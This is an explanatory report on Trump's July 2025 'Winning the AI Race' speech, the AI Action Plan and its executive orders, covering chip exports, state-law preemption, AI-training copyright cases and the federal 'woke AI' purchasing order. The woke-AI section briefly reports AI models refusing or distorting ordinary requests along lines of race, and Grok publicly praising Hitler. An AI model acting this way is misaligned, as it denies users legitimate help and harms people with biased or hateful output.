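# Donald Trump's July 2025 "Winning the AI Race" speech and the AI Action Plan

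## The speech, the plan and the race with China

On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump gave a speech on artificial intelligence (AI) at a Washington summit called "Winning the AI Race". The White House released America's AI Action Plan (the Plan) the same day, and Trump signed three executive orders on stage. Executive orders are written presidential instructions that bind federal agencies but cannot change statutes. In the speech Trump argued that America is in a race with China that it must win, that AI companies cannot pay for every book and article their systems learn from, that the government should stop buying "woke" AI, and that artificial intelligence needs a better name.

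Most of the systems at issue are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train such a model to produce text in reply to a prompt by running it over very large amounts of text, such as books and articles, and adjusting its internal numbers. Training requires many specialized chips, which sit in data centers and use a lot of electricity. Trump spoke at length about power plants because of this demand for electricity.

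Trump began speaking at 5:21 p.m. in the Andrew W. Mellon Auditorium, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing Executive Orders at the Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2025). Nextgov's *Trump signs 3 executive orders to advance AI* (2025) identified the hosts as the All-In podcast, a technology and business show, and the Hill and Valley Forum, a group that brings together Washington and Silicon Valley. Claims Journal (2025) reported beforehand that the podcast's presenters were organizing the event. One of them, David Sacks, was also Trump's chief adviser on AI.

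Hundreds of people attended, according to NTD's *Trump Releases AI Action Plan, Signs 3 Executive Orders* (2025). They included several cabinet members, Senator Ted Cruz, and Jensen Huang and Lisa Su, the heads of the chip designers Nvidia and AMD. Roll Call's transcript, *Donald Trump Delivers an AI Policy Speech and Signs Executive Orders* (2025), is about 9,000 words long. Trump spent sixteen minutes on trade deals, the election and thanking people in the room before he reached AI.

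### The Plan and the orders

Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on 23 January 2025, in his first week in office, gave officials 180 days to write the Plan, according to AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan*. The 28-page Plan contains more than 90 policy actions, according to Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'* (2025). Trump told the audience that he would be signing the Plan, but he signed the three executive orders instead. The Plan lists what the administration intends to do, and most of the items need an agency to act before anything changes.

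The plan has three pillars, listed on the White House web page *America's AI Action Plan*. The first is to accelerate innovation, and its fifteen headings include cutting regulation, worker training, scientific datasets and research into how AI models work. The second is to build infrastructure, which covers data centers, chip factories, a larger electric grid and the workforce for all of them. The third, on diplomacy and security, covers exports to allies, tighter controls on chips, biosecurity and the testing of advanced models for national security risks.

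Trump also listed three pillars in the speech, but they differ from the Plan's. His first was infrastructure, his second was to get "the entire world running on the backbone of American technology", and his third was that "once and for all we are getting rid of woke". No pillar of the Plan matches the third. The Plan addresses ideological bias under one of the fifteen headings in its first pillar, and in its introduction as a principle that applies throughout. Trump's three pillars match the three orders he was about to sign, and probably came from them.

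| Subject | Trump in the speech | The Plan | The orders of 23 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers and power | First pillar | Second pillar | Faster federal permits |
| AI exports | Second pillar | One heading in the third pillar, next to tighter chip controls | Government support for export packages |
| "Woke" AI | Third pillar | One heading in the first pillar | Rules for federal purchasing |
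| State AI laws | One federal standard to replace them | Less AI funding for states with burdensome rules | Nothing |

The permit order eases federal rules for AI data centers and the equipment that serves them. It also revokes an infrastructure order that President Joe Biden issued in his last week in office, according to the law firm Akin's *President Trump Signs Executive Orders on AI* (2025). Under the export order, the Secretary of Commerce must set up an American AI Exports Program. Companies propose "full-stack" packages with everything a foreign buyer would need, from chips and data systems to models, security and finished applications. The winning proposals can get federal loans, guarantees and technical help. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025), the packages are for "allies and partners" and must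 comply with export controls, the government's limits on selling certain goods abroad. The third order sets conditions on the language models that agencies buy.

### The race argument

Trump never laid the argument out in order, but the steps are all in the transcript:

1. AI matters more than almost anything else. It "will determine so much about the future of civilization itself".
2. Some country will lead in it. If America does not, its children will live on a planet "controlled by the algorithms of the adversaries".
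3. America is ahead. It leads China "very, very substantially".
4. It could still lose, through too much regulation, too little electricity, or by keeping its technology from foreign buyers.
5. So it is now American policy "to do whatever it takes to lead the world".

Trump also used this argument elsewhere in the speech, giving "China's not doing it" as one reason American companies should not have to pay for each work they train on.

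Trump was less sure of the first step than the quotation suggests. Later he said that everybody tells him AI will dominate every industry, and added, "I don't know if that's true", though he said many brilliant people think so. A moment later he went back to saying "It will dominate everything."

The argument depends mostly on its second step, that it matters who leads, and Trump gave no argument for that step. Whether it matters depends on how long a lead lasts. If a rival can copy the best model within months, being first brings some money and prestige but not much else. If a lead tends to grow, for example because AI speeds up the development of better AI, being first could be worth large sacrifices. People who agree on every other step can still reach very different conclusions because they disagree on this one.

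Steps three and five also conflict. A country that is far ahead can slow down for a safety test or a court case without losing its lead, but one that is barely ahead perhaps cannot. Step four is meant to resolve this conflict, but Trump's account of the danger changed during the speech. He said that regulation by "individual smaller units", by which he meant the states, was "the only thing that can stop it". Eighteen minutes later he said that "the greatest threat of all" was to forfeit the race by pushing partners toward rival technology.

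It is also unclear how hostile the race is supposed to be. Right after the line about adversaries' algorithms, Trump said that America was getting along very well with China and that he had "a lot of respect for President Xi". The two remarks are compatible if the race is mainly commercial, since countries often compete for markets while staying on good terms. They are harder to reconcile if the race is for military advantage, and the Plan's introduction says the winner will gain "broad economic and military benefits".

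Trump said in the speech that AI brings "peril as well as" progress, but he named no particular peril and concluded that this was more reason to make sure America pioneers it "first and best". That follows if the danger is that a hostile government gets powerful AI first, but not if the danger lies in the systems themselves. A model that its own developers cannot predict is no safer because it was built in America, and hurrying leaves less time to study it. The Plan is more careful on this point than the speech. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), AGORA's copy of the Plan, acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", and that this makes it hard to rely on them where lives are at stake. It proposes a government research program on understanding and controlling AI systems, but does not propose a slower pace.

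### What would count as winning

The Plan's introduction compares the AI race to the space race, and Trump made a similar comparison. Unlike the space race, the AI race has no finish line that everyone would recognize, and the speech and the Plan together suggest at least three possible finish lines.

One way to win the race is to have the best model, which seems to be what "first and best" means. Another is to have the most computing power. Trump promised "the largest, most powerful and most advanced AI infrastructure" on the planet, and said that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were putting at least $320 billion into data centers and other AI infrastructure that year. A third is to have the most users. The White House comes closest to defining victory on its page *AI Action Plan*, which says that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and collect the benefits.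 An ecosystem includes chips, models, applications and customers, so the phrase suggests having the most users more than the other two meanings, but doesn't quite exclude them.

The answer to "who is ahead?" depends on this choice. CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, annotated the Plan on the day it came out. Vivek Chilukuri judged that the United States had "clear leadership or leverage" at nearly every level, from chips to applications, which supports Trump's third step. But Caleb Withers wrote that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone may download and modify, were beating American ones in both capability and use. The White House wants American open models to become global standards in business and research. By that measure, on the day Trump called America's lead very substantial, the country was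 behind in an important part of the market.

Trump's claim about electricity is more accurate. He said that in Biden's last year China added 11 times as much generating capacity as the United States. According to official figures, China added roughly 430 gigawatts in 2024 and the United States added 49, so the multiple was about nine. To keep his promise to add "at least as much electric capacity as China", America would therefore have to build about nine times as much each year as it did in 2024. The lesson he drew about the need to compete with China's coal plants is less well supported, because more than four fifths of the capacity China added in 2024 was solar and wind. Solar and wind also produce less electricity per gigawatt than coal or nuclear plants do, so the gap in actual output is smaller than the gap in capacity.

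### Selling chips to the other runner

The uncertainty about what winning means has its most practical effect on chip policy. The Biden administration had relied on export controls. The last of these, the Diffusion Framework of January 2025, governed how much advanced computing power each country could buy. Trump mocked it in the speech and said it drove "even our friends into the arms of China". Janet Egan, also writing for CNAS, agreed that the framework caused a backlash among allies, and described Trump's approach as a real change that puts promoting American technology abroad ahead of restricting it.

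That argument supports selling to Saudi Arabia or Japan, but not to China, which it treats as a rival. The Plan's third pillar calls for stricter enforcement of chip controls, but in practice the administration loosened the controls on China. In April 2025 it had in effect stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy earlier controls. In mid-July, about a week before the speech, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to license those sales. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from such chips. In December 2025 Trump said that he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much stronger chip, with 25% going to the government.

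Whether selling Nvidia chips to China fits the race argument depends on what winning means. If it means that the world runs on American technology, the sales can fit, because Chinese developers who build on Nvidia chips have less reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers, and Nvidia earns money for research. If it means having the most computing power or the best model, the sales help China get what it finds hardest to make for itself. Either position is coherent, but it is inconsistent to use the second definition to argue against regulation at home, on the grounds that any delay might give China the lead, and the first to justify Nvidia's sales.

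### The trouble with "dominance"

Chilukuri argued that the race language makes it harder for America to win. The Plan calls for American "dominance" and also for allies to build on American technology, and foreign governments notice both. Chilukuri wrote that these governments were already uneasy about depending on American cloud companies, and that they worry Washington will use its hold over their AI as it has used its hold over trade. Trump opened the speech with nearly five minutes on trade deals and tariffs, including rates of up to 50 percent for countries America had not been getting along with.

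The administration's answer is that some country's technology will spread, and that it should be America's rather than China's. The purpose section of the export order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025), presents worldwide adoption as a way to strengthen alliances and secure "continued technological dominance". As evidence, Trump cited his trip to the Middle East in May, where he said every leader was "thrilled to do business with American tech firms". This is a good reply to people who want to restrict exports but a weaker one to Chilukuri, because making American technology easier to buy doesn't reduce a government's fear of being cut off. That government may want a second supplier, and it can download Chinese models and run them on its own machines, where no foreign company can switch them off.

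### One federal standard

To reduce over-regulation, Trump called for "a single federal standard, not 50 different states regulating this industry of the future", meaning one national set of AI rules that overrides state AI laws. He argued that if every state makes its own rules, "the most restrictive state of all will be the one that rules", because companies will build their products to satisfy the strictest state's rules. He gave California's car emissions rules as an example.

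The reasoning is sound where a state's market is too big to abandon and a product is too expensive to vary by location. But it supports uniform rules, which can still be strict. Trump said he wanted rules, provided they were "more brilliant than even the technology itself", but he did not say what they should contain. He also made the same complaint about Europe and Asia, where a company might have to "cater to the toughest country", a problem Congress cannot fix by passing a law.

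On state AI laws, the speech went well beyond the Plan. Under the Plan, agencies that give out AI-related funding would consider a state's AI rules and limit funding where those rules might make it less effective. The same paragraph says the federal government should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws". The Plan was modest on this point because Congress had just removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's tax and spending bill. Chilukuri read the funding clause as an attempt to get a similar effect by other means, and thought the strength of the threat would depend on how much federal money officials decide to call "AI-related".

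None of the three July orders addressed state law. Trump signed an order that did on 11 December 2025 (Office of the Federal Register, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework*, 2025). It directs the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considers most burdensome. States with laws on the list risk losing some federal broadband money. Trump's advisers must also draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state laws.

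Only the bill would create the national standard Trump asked for in July. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the task force can win only where a state law already conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. Even if the task force won repeatedly in court, it would remove state rules one at a time without creating a national standard to replace them.

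## Copyright: must AI companies pay for what they train on?

Just before he called for a single federal standard, Trump spent less than two minutes on copyright. Nobody can have a successful AI program, he said, if they have to pay for "every single article, book or anything else that you've read or studied". In the Roll Call transcript he gives four reasons:

1. Reading is not infringement. A person who reads a book gains "great knowledge" without violating copyright law.
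2. Training an AI model is like reading, so AI must be free "to use that pool of knowledge" too.
3. Making deals with every content provider is "not doable".
4. "China's not doing it", and American companies have to be able to "play by the same set of rules".

He also set a limit: "Of course, you can't copy or plagiarize an article."

News reports conflated three positions: that AI companies should not have to pay for each work separately, that they should not have to pay for training material at all, and, most extreme, that a model may output anything, including copies of the works it learned from. Trump stated the first and rejected the third. Complete Music Update's *Getting AI companies to agree to licensing deals with copyright owners* (2025) came close to attributing the second to him, reporting that he thought it "not doable" to expect companies to seek permission before training on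 any protected work.

That interpretation goes further than Trump's words. He repeatedly spoke of paying for *every* work, which leaves room for bulk deals or for one payment to a body that represents many authors. But his reasoning supports the broader interpretation. If training is like reading, and reading doesn't infringe copyright, then companies owe nothing for any of the works they train on.

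Neither the Plan nor any of the three orders addresses copyright. Months earlier, TechSpot had reported that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wanted the Plan to back its legal position, and that it too cited the race with China. Officials left copyright out because they thought the courts should decide, according to a Politico report cited by Complete Music Update. Trump could not have settled the matter with an order, because copyright is set by statute.

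### Fair use

Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to copy a work and distribute copies. Fair use is the main exception. It allows some copying without permission, and judges decide case by case by weighing four factors in the Copyright Act. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), a brief supporting OpenAI and Microsoft against the *New York Times*, sets them out:

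- The purpose and character of the use. Commercial use counts against the copier. "Transformative" use, which does something new with the material, counts in the copier's favor.
- The nature of the work. Fiction gets more protection than a collection of facts.
- How much of the work the copier took.
- The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

The first and last factors usually decide the case. Google, for example, scanned millions of whole books without permission to build a search tool. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that this was fair use because the tool served a new purpose and displayed only short snippets, which could not replace the books.

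The department also divided the making of a language model into three stages, each of which may raise its own legal question. A developer acquires the works, then copies them to train the model, and finally the model produces output for users. Trump's contrast between copying and learning does not fit these stages well, because a developer has to copy whole works to train on them. "You can't copy" makes sense as a rule about output. He said nothing about how companies acquire the works, which turned out to be the expensive stage.

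### Is training like reading?

Trump's first premise, that copyright does not cover reading, is correct. Critics reply that the reader, a library or an advertiser normally paid for the copy being read.

Judge William Alsup accepted both points in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which he decided in San Francisco a month before the speech. Three authors had sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The company had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. It had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. Alsup held that training on books and scanning the purchased ones were both fair use, but that building a permanent library out of pirated copies was not. He wrote that people may have to pay for access to a text, but that it would be "unthinkable" to make them pay each time they later draw on it.

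This gives Trump most of what he asked for, but companies must obtain their copies lawfully. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF 2026), a digital rights group, opposed such a condition in a brief for a different AI lawsuit. It argued that fair use should not depend on where a copy came from, because that rule would threaten other uses that benefit the public.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in the same courthouse. Thirteen authors had sued Meta over its Llama models. Chhabria also ruled for the company and found training highly transformative, but he rejected the comparison with human learners. He reasoned that teaching children to write is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing books in very little time. He called the resulting harm "market dilution". A model can, for example, flood the market for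 romance novels without copying a sentence from existing ones. Meta won because the authors barely raised this argument and offered no real evidence for it. Chhabria wrote that in most cases developers "will generally need to pay copyright holders", but that remark is not binding because it did not decide the case.

The US Copyright Office had taken a middle position in a May 2025 report, which concluded that only some AI training is fair use. It said that copying huge numbers of works to make commercial content that competes with them goes beyond fair use, especially if the developer got the works illegally. The office rejected the comparison between training and reading because people remember what they read imperfectly, while a developer makes exact copies and a model processes them at a speed no person can match. It added that the aim of learning does not excuse all copying, since a student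 may not copy a whole library in order to learn. Trump dismissed the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report came out, and she sued to get her job back.

The U.S. Department of Justice gave the best defense of Trump's analogy. As a teenager, the writer Joan Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. The department argued that, by Chhabria's logic, Didion would have owed Hemingway money for everything she later published, since her books competed with those of other authors. Copyright protects a writer's expression, not a genre, so the law does not recognize competition from books that copy nothing as a harm. The department also pointed out that no court had decided a case on dilution, which Chhabria himself appeared to acknowledge.

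The Didion example shows that learning from a writer and then competing with them cannot be enough for infringement. It does not answer Chhabria's point about scale, because one novelist cannot flood a market. So the disagreement is more about whether the fourth fair use factor, "the effect of the use upon the potential market," includes competition from new works that copy nothing than about whether models learn as people do. The text of the statute does not settle this. There is also little evidence, since the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* never measured how much AI books had reduced their sales. Better evidence may come from two lawsuits that book publishers brought against Meta and Google in 2026. *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026) described them as centered on dilution.

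### What Anthropic paid for

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated copies. Six days before Trump's speech, Alsup allowed the three authors to represent everyone whose books were in the pirate libraries and met conditions such as prompt copyright registration. Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion in September 2025, and the court gave final approval in July 2026, according to Mills's *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (2026).

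The settlement covers about 482,000 works, far fewer than the seven million downloads, because many of those were duplicates or did not meet the conditions. The $1.5 billion comes to about $3,100 per work before lawyers' fees, and authors often share that with their publishers.

Anthropic had a strong reason to settle even though it had won on the question of training. Copyright owners may seek statutory damages, which normally start at $750 per work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For 482,000 works, the total would be between about $360 million and $72 billion.

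Mills called the settlement a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material, but Anthropic was paying for piracy, since Alsup had already held that the training was lawful. The settlement covers only past conduct, requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, and gives it no license for future training. If Anthropic had bought one copy of each book at, say, $20, it would have spent less than $10 million, and under Alsup's ruling it would have owed the authors nothing more. The authors would have received nothing if the copies were second-hand.

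### Are the deals "not doable"?

Trump was right if he meant that AI companies can't negotiate separately with every rights holder. A large model learns from billions of web pages, many by people nobody could trace. For books alone, paying $3,000 for each of seven million copies would cost $21 billion. He was wrong to add that there would be thousands of negotiations "for every time we use AI", because a developer would need a license when it trains a model, not each time somebody asks the model a question.

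But AI companies can pay for training data without signing millions of separate contracts, because a publisher can license thousands of works in one. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered authors a deal under which an AI company, reportedly Microsoft, would pay $5,000 per title for three years of training use, split between author and publisher. News organizations including the Associated Press, the *Financial Times* and the *New York Times* have signed deals with AI companies, and some of these deals also cover displaying articles to users.

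Collective licensing goes further by having one organization grant permission on behalf of many owners, collect the money and distribute it. American radio stations pay songwriters this way. It works less well for the open web, where most authors belong to no such organization. The law firm Pinsent Masons' *Training AI on copyrighted content is not infringing, says Trump administration* describes a different approach in European law, which lets developers mine text commercially unless the owner has objected in a machine-readable form. This spares developers most of the negotiations.

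The U.S. Department of Justice did not repeat Trump's claim that licensing deals are not doable. In a footnote, it took "no position" on whether licensing would be feasible, and noted that publishers have made deals for content such as paywalled articles. It objected to the cost, arguing that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford the fees and that much of the money would go to old media companies with large archives. The cost is a reasonable worry for a startup, though a fee that rose with a developer's revenue would address much of it. According to Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, Vivek Shah, who runs the publisher Ziff Davis, called the argument muddled because the department complained about the burden of licensing without saying whether licensing could work.

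### "China's not doing it"

This could mean that Chinese law does not require payment, or that Chinese companies do not pay in practice. The first claim is doubtful. China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer such services to the public to train on data from lawful sources and not to infringe others' intellectual property. None of the exceptions listed in China's copyright statute expressly covers commercial AI training.

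Chinese courts have ruled against AI services mainly over their output. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a company to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, because its image generator produced pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The court did not order the company to remove Ultraman from training data, because another firm had trained the model. Later that year a court in Hangzhou ordered a platform to pay 30,000 yuan after its users trained add-on models to draw the same character. The Hangzhou court suggested that judges should be more tolerant of training than of infringing output, a distinction similar to Trump's.

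Trump's claim is more plausible as a description of practice. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, reported in 2024 that it had used about a million e-books from the pirate library Anna's Archive for one of its models. It is unclear how strictly Chinese regulators enforce the 2023 rule against such use. But Meta also downloaded books from Anna's Archive, so the use of pirated training data is not unique to China.

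Even if the claim were entirely true, it would be a reason for Congress to change the law, and would do little to help a judge decide what the law already is. Its strength also depends on how much payment would slow American companies down. Anthropic's settlement, the largest known American copyright payout, is less than half a percent of the $320 billion that Trump said four companies were putting into AI infrastructure that year, though paying for far more material would cost far more. A bigger obstacle may be owners who refuse to license at any price, since a Chinese rival could train on their work anyway.

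### The government's position and the ROSS ruling

In March 2026 the administration published a national policy framework with recommendations to Congress. It said that training on copyrighted material "does not violate copyright laws", but acknowledged that others disagree and, as Pinsent Masons reported, supported letting the courts decide. It asked Congress not to interfere with that decision. It also suggested that Congress consider letting rights holders negotiate payment collectively, provided the law did not say when a license is required.

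So the administration's written policy allows for the bulk payments that Trump's remarks did not exclude, but it may not produce many of them. If courts hold that training is fair use, an AI company has little reason to pay a collective for text it can already get lawfully. Another problem, according to Gill Dennis, a lawyer at the firm, is that copyright owners can sue only if they know a company used their work, and the framework would not make developers disclose what they train on.

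The administration had been leaving the question to the courts, but six months later, on 1 September 2026, the Justice Department filed its brief in the OpenAI case. This was apparently the federal government's first direct intervention in a lawsuit over AI training, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Fischer and Flynn reported that the filing surprised the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office. Such a brief can influence a judge but does not bind one. In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, the copyright scholar Matthew Sag (2026) thought the department had mostly got the law right.

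The next important ruling, however, went against the AI developer. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, decided *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* called it the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. ROSS was a startup that built a search engine for lawyers. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court opinions. They took many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters writes for its Westlaw database. The case concerned 2,243 headnotes that the trial judge found ROSS had copied beyond reasonable dispute.

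ROSS had cited the Justice Department's brief to the court, and Thomson Reuters replied that the brief did not help ROSS, as Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reported. The court ruled against ROSS. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, and that copying them was not fair use because ROSS meant to compete directly with Westlaw and used them for "a highly similar purpose".

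The ruling is hard to reconcile with Trump's rule that AI may learn from a work as long as it does not copy it. The ROSS search engine answered questions only with passages from court opinions, which are in the public domain. It never displayed a headnote, but the court still held ROSS liable for the copying done to train it.

There are good reasons not to apply the result directly to ChatGPT or Claude. Montgomery-Reeves noted that the ROSS system was not generative AI, since it created no new text. ROSS also advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw, whereas a chatbot developer can argue that its product does something different from a novel or a newspaper. And the ruling does not bind courts in New York and California, where many of the big AI cases are.

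Commentators disagreed about how far the appeals court's ruling reaches. Mills took it to mean that training is not fair use if a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. The trial judge's 2025 decision offers some support for this reading. It gave substantial weight to the harm ROSS did to a market for legal training data, as Sag explained in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025). But the appeals court's summary of its holding rests on direct competition and similar purpose. Alsup and Chhabria had both refused to count lost training fees as market harm. Chhabria reasoned that the argument is circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the law already entitles the owner to charge one.

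In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, a group that represents rights holders, Madigan (2026) thought the reasoning threatened chatbot developers too. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance, a group that supports wide access to knowledge, thought the court had misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea.

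The *New York Times* case against OpenAI and Microsoft will test the argument on a generative model. Both sides had until 4 September 2026 to file motions for a ruling without a trial, and the case was still pending in November.

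## The order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing

Trump signed an order against "woke" AI. "Woke" is a mostly disparaging word for left-wing views on race, sex and identity. Trump said that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", and that the government would now deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality". This part of the speech takes less than three minutes in Roll Call's transcript, and almost half of it is a separate complaint that Biden's subsidies for chip factories forced companies to hire "woke people".

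Trump blamed Biden for the problem in AI too, saying a Biden order had made "toxic diversity, equity and inclusion ideology" a guiding principle of American AI development. Diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs are meant to widen opportunities for groups that have faced discrimination.

The claim has some basis. Biden's October 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), lists eight guiding principles, including that AI policies must be consistent with "advancing equity and civil rights". But that principle is about AI systems that discriminate against people in areas such as hiring, housing and healthcare, and does not cover what a chatbot should say about race or sex. Trump also said the principle meant "the end of your development", which is hard to reconcile with his claim in the same speech that America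 was far ahead of China. He had revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, so he did not need a new order to undo it.

### What the order requires

Executive Order 14319, in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), covers large language models bought by executive departments, the military departments, independent agencies and corporations the government wholly owns. It does not apply to Congress, the courts, the states or private customers. Agencies may buy only models developed in accordance with two Unbiased AI Principles:

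- Truth-seeking. A model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality. A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

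The order cites three incidents as evidence, without naming the companies. One model changed the race or sex of Vikings, popes and America's founders when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. A third generated a response advising a user not to "misgender" anyone, even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The first description fits Google's Gemini, which also drew Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers in February 2024. Google apologized and suspended the feature.

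That was a failure of accuracy. But two of the three incidents involve pictures, while the order covers models that produce text. All three show a left-leaning bias. The order does not mention that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in public posts two weeks before the speech, after xAI told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

Each new contract must require the model to comply with the principles. If the model doesn't comply, the vendor gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the agency then ends the contract, the vendor pays the cost of taking the system out of service.

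Vendors can satisfy the neutrality principle fairly easily, because they may disclose a model's ideological judgments instead of removing them. They can do this through evaluations, specifications or the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything. A developer could apparently sell the government a slanted model if users could readily find out about the slant. Trump had described the order more simply, as a ban on buying AI "infused with partisan bias or ideological agendas".

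The Plan recommends contracting only with developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", which could cover everything a company sells, while the order applies only to the model the agency buys. The order also told the White House budget office to allow for technical limitations, leave vendors room to choose their own methods, and make appropriate exceptions for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or military command.

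### From the budget office to the contracts

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued instructions for carrying out the order on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, by OMB director Vought (2025), told agencies to ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy; a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores; guidance for users; and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Large developers already publish most of this.

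An agency that wants more assurance, for example because the public will use the model, can also ask for system prompts, content filters and bias test results, and about changes made to satisfy foreign regulators. The memo discourages demands for model weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It exempts national security systems and AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration, and it expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

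Vought set no minimum score for models and named no test they must pass. His version of the neutrality principle mentions "ideological dogmas" but omits the order's phrase "such as DEI". In *Lawfare*, Hickok (2026) criticized the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies need to amend only where practicable. In its one strong provision, the memo directs agencies to make the relevant requirements "material" to payment. This helps an agency end a contract for default and may also expose vendors to fraud claims for triple damages if they knowingly misstate their compliance.

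Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and some took much longer. They also wrote quite different rules.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to contracting officers dated 8 May, contains a clause stricter than the order. While the order bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments, a system covered by the clause may not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default, even unintentionally. Contractors must test for bias and fix, at their own expense, any that the government finds. If they fail to do so in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or terminate the contract. The clause does not apply to the contracts under which outside organizations manage the department's national laboratories.

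The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that the whole government can use, took the opposite approach. Its March 2026 draft AI procurement clause named DEI as an "ideological dogma" and could have required contractors to pay for decommissioning, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections to a revised draft that summer.

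The final clause drops most references to the Unbiased AI Principles and the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that vendors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factually and must admit uncertainty, which keeps most of the truth-seeking principle but little of the neutrality principle. GSA may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend them at any time. It capped a contractor's decommissioning costs at 25% of the order, which would be 25 cents on a $1 order. Several developers had offered agencies their chatbots for $1 or less in 2025.

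The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it applies when a language model handles government data and is a material feature of what the government is buying.

The Pentagon followed a day later with a memo that requires compliance but gives officials templates they can adapt to each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). An earlier, more ambitious Pentagon strategy memo had ordered benchmarks within 90 days to make "model objectivity" a primary criterion for buying AI. A critic quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* called that deadline unrealistic.

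No agency is publicly known to have refused or ended a contract under the order. The closest case is Anthropic's. In February 2026 Trump told all agencies to stop using its products and called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", but the dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use.

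### Accuracy, neutrality and agreement

Whether the principles are workable depends on distinguishing accuracy, neutrality, and agreement with the government of the day. An answer is accurate if it fits the evidence, and neutral if it takes no side on a question that evidence alone cannot settle. The order requires accuracy and neutrality, not agreement, but the officials who judge compliance work for the president.

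If a user asks whether humans are the main cause of recent global warming, truth-seeking requires a model to say yes, because the evidence supports it, and to acknowledge uncertainty about matters such as how much warming is still to come. That answer is not an ideological judgment just because it will please one party more than the other. It also contradicts Trump, who mocked talk of "the carbon footprint" in the speech and told the United Nations two months later that climate change was a "con job". A model that gave the accurate answer should comply with the order. Whether it would comply with the Energy Department's clause is less clear, because a ban on disfavoring "any viewpoint", read literally, also protects false ones.

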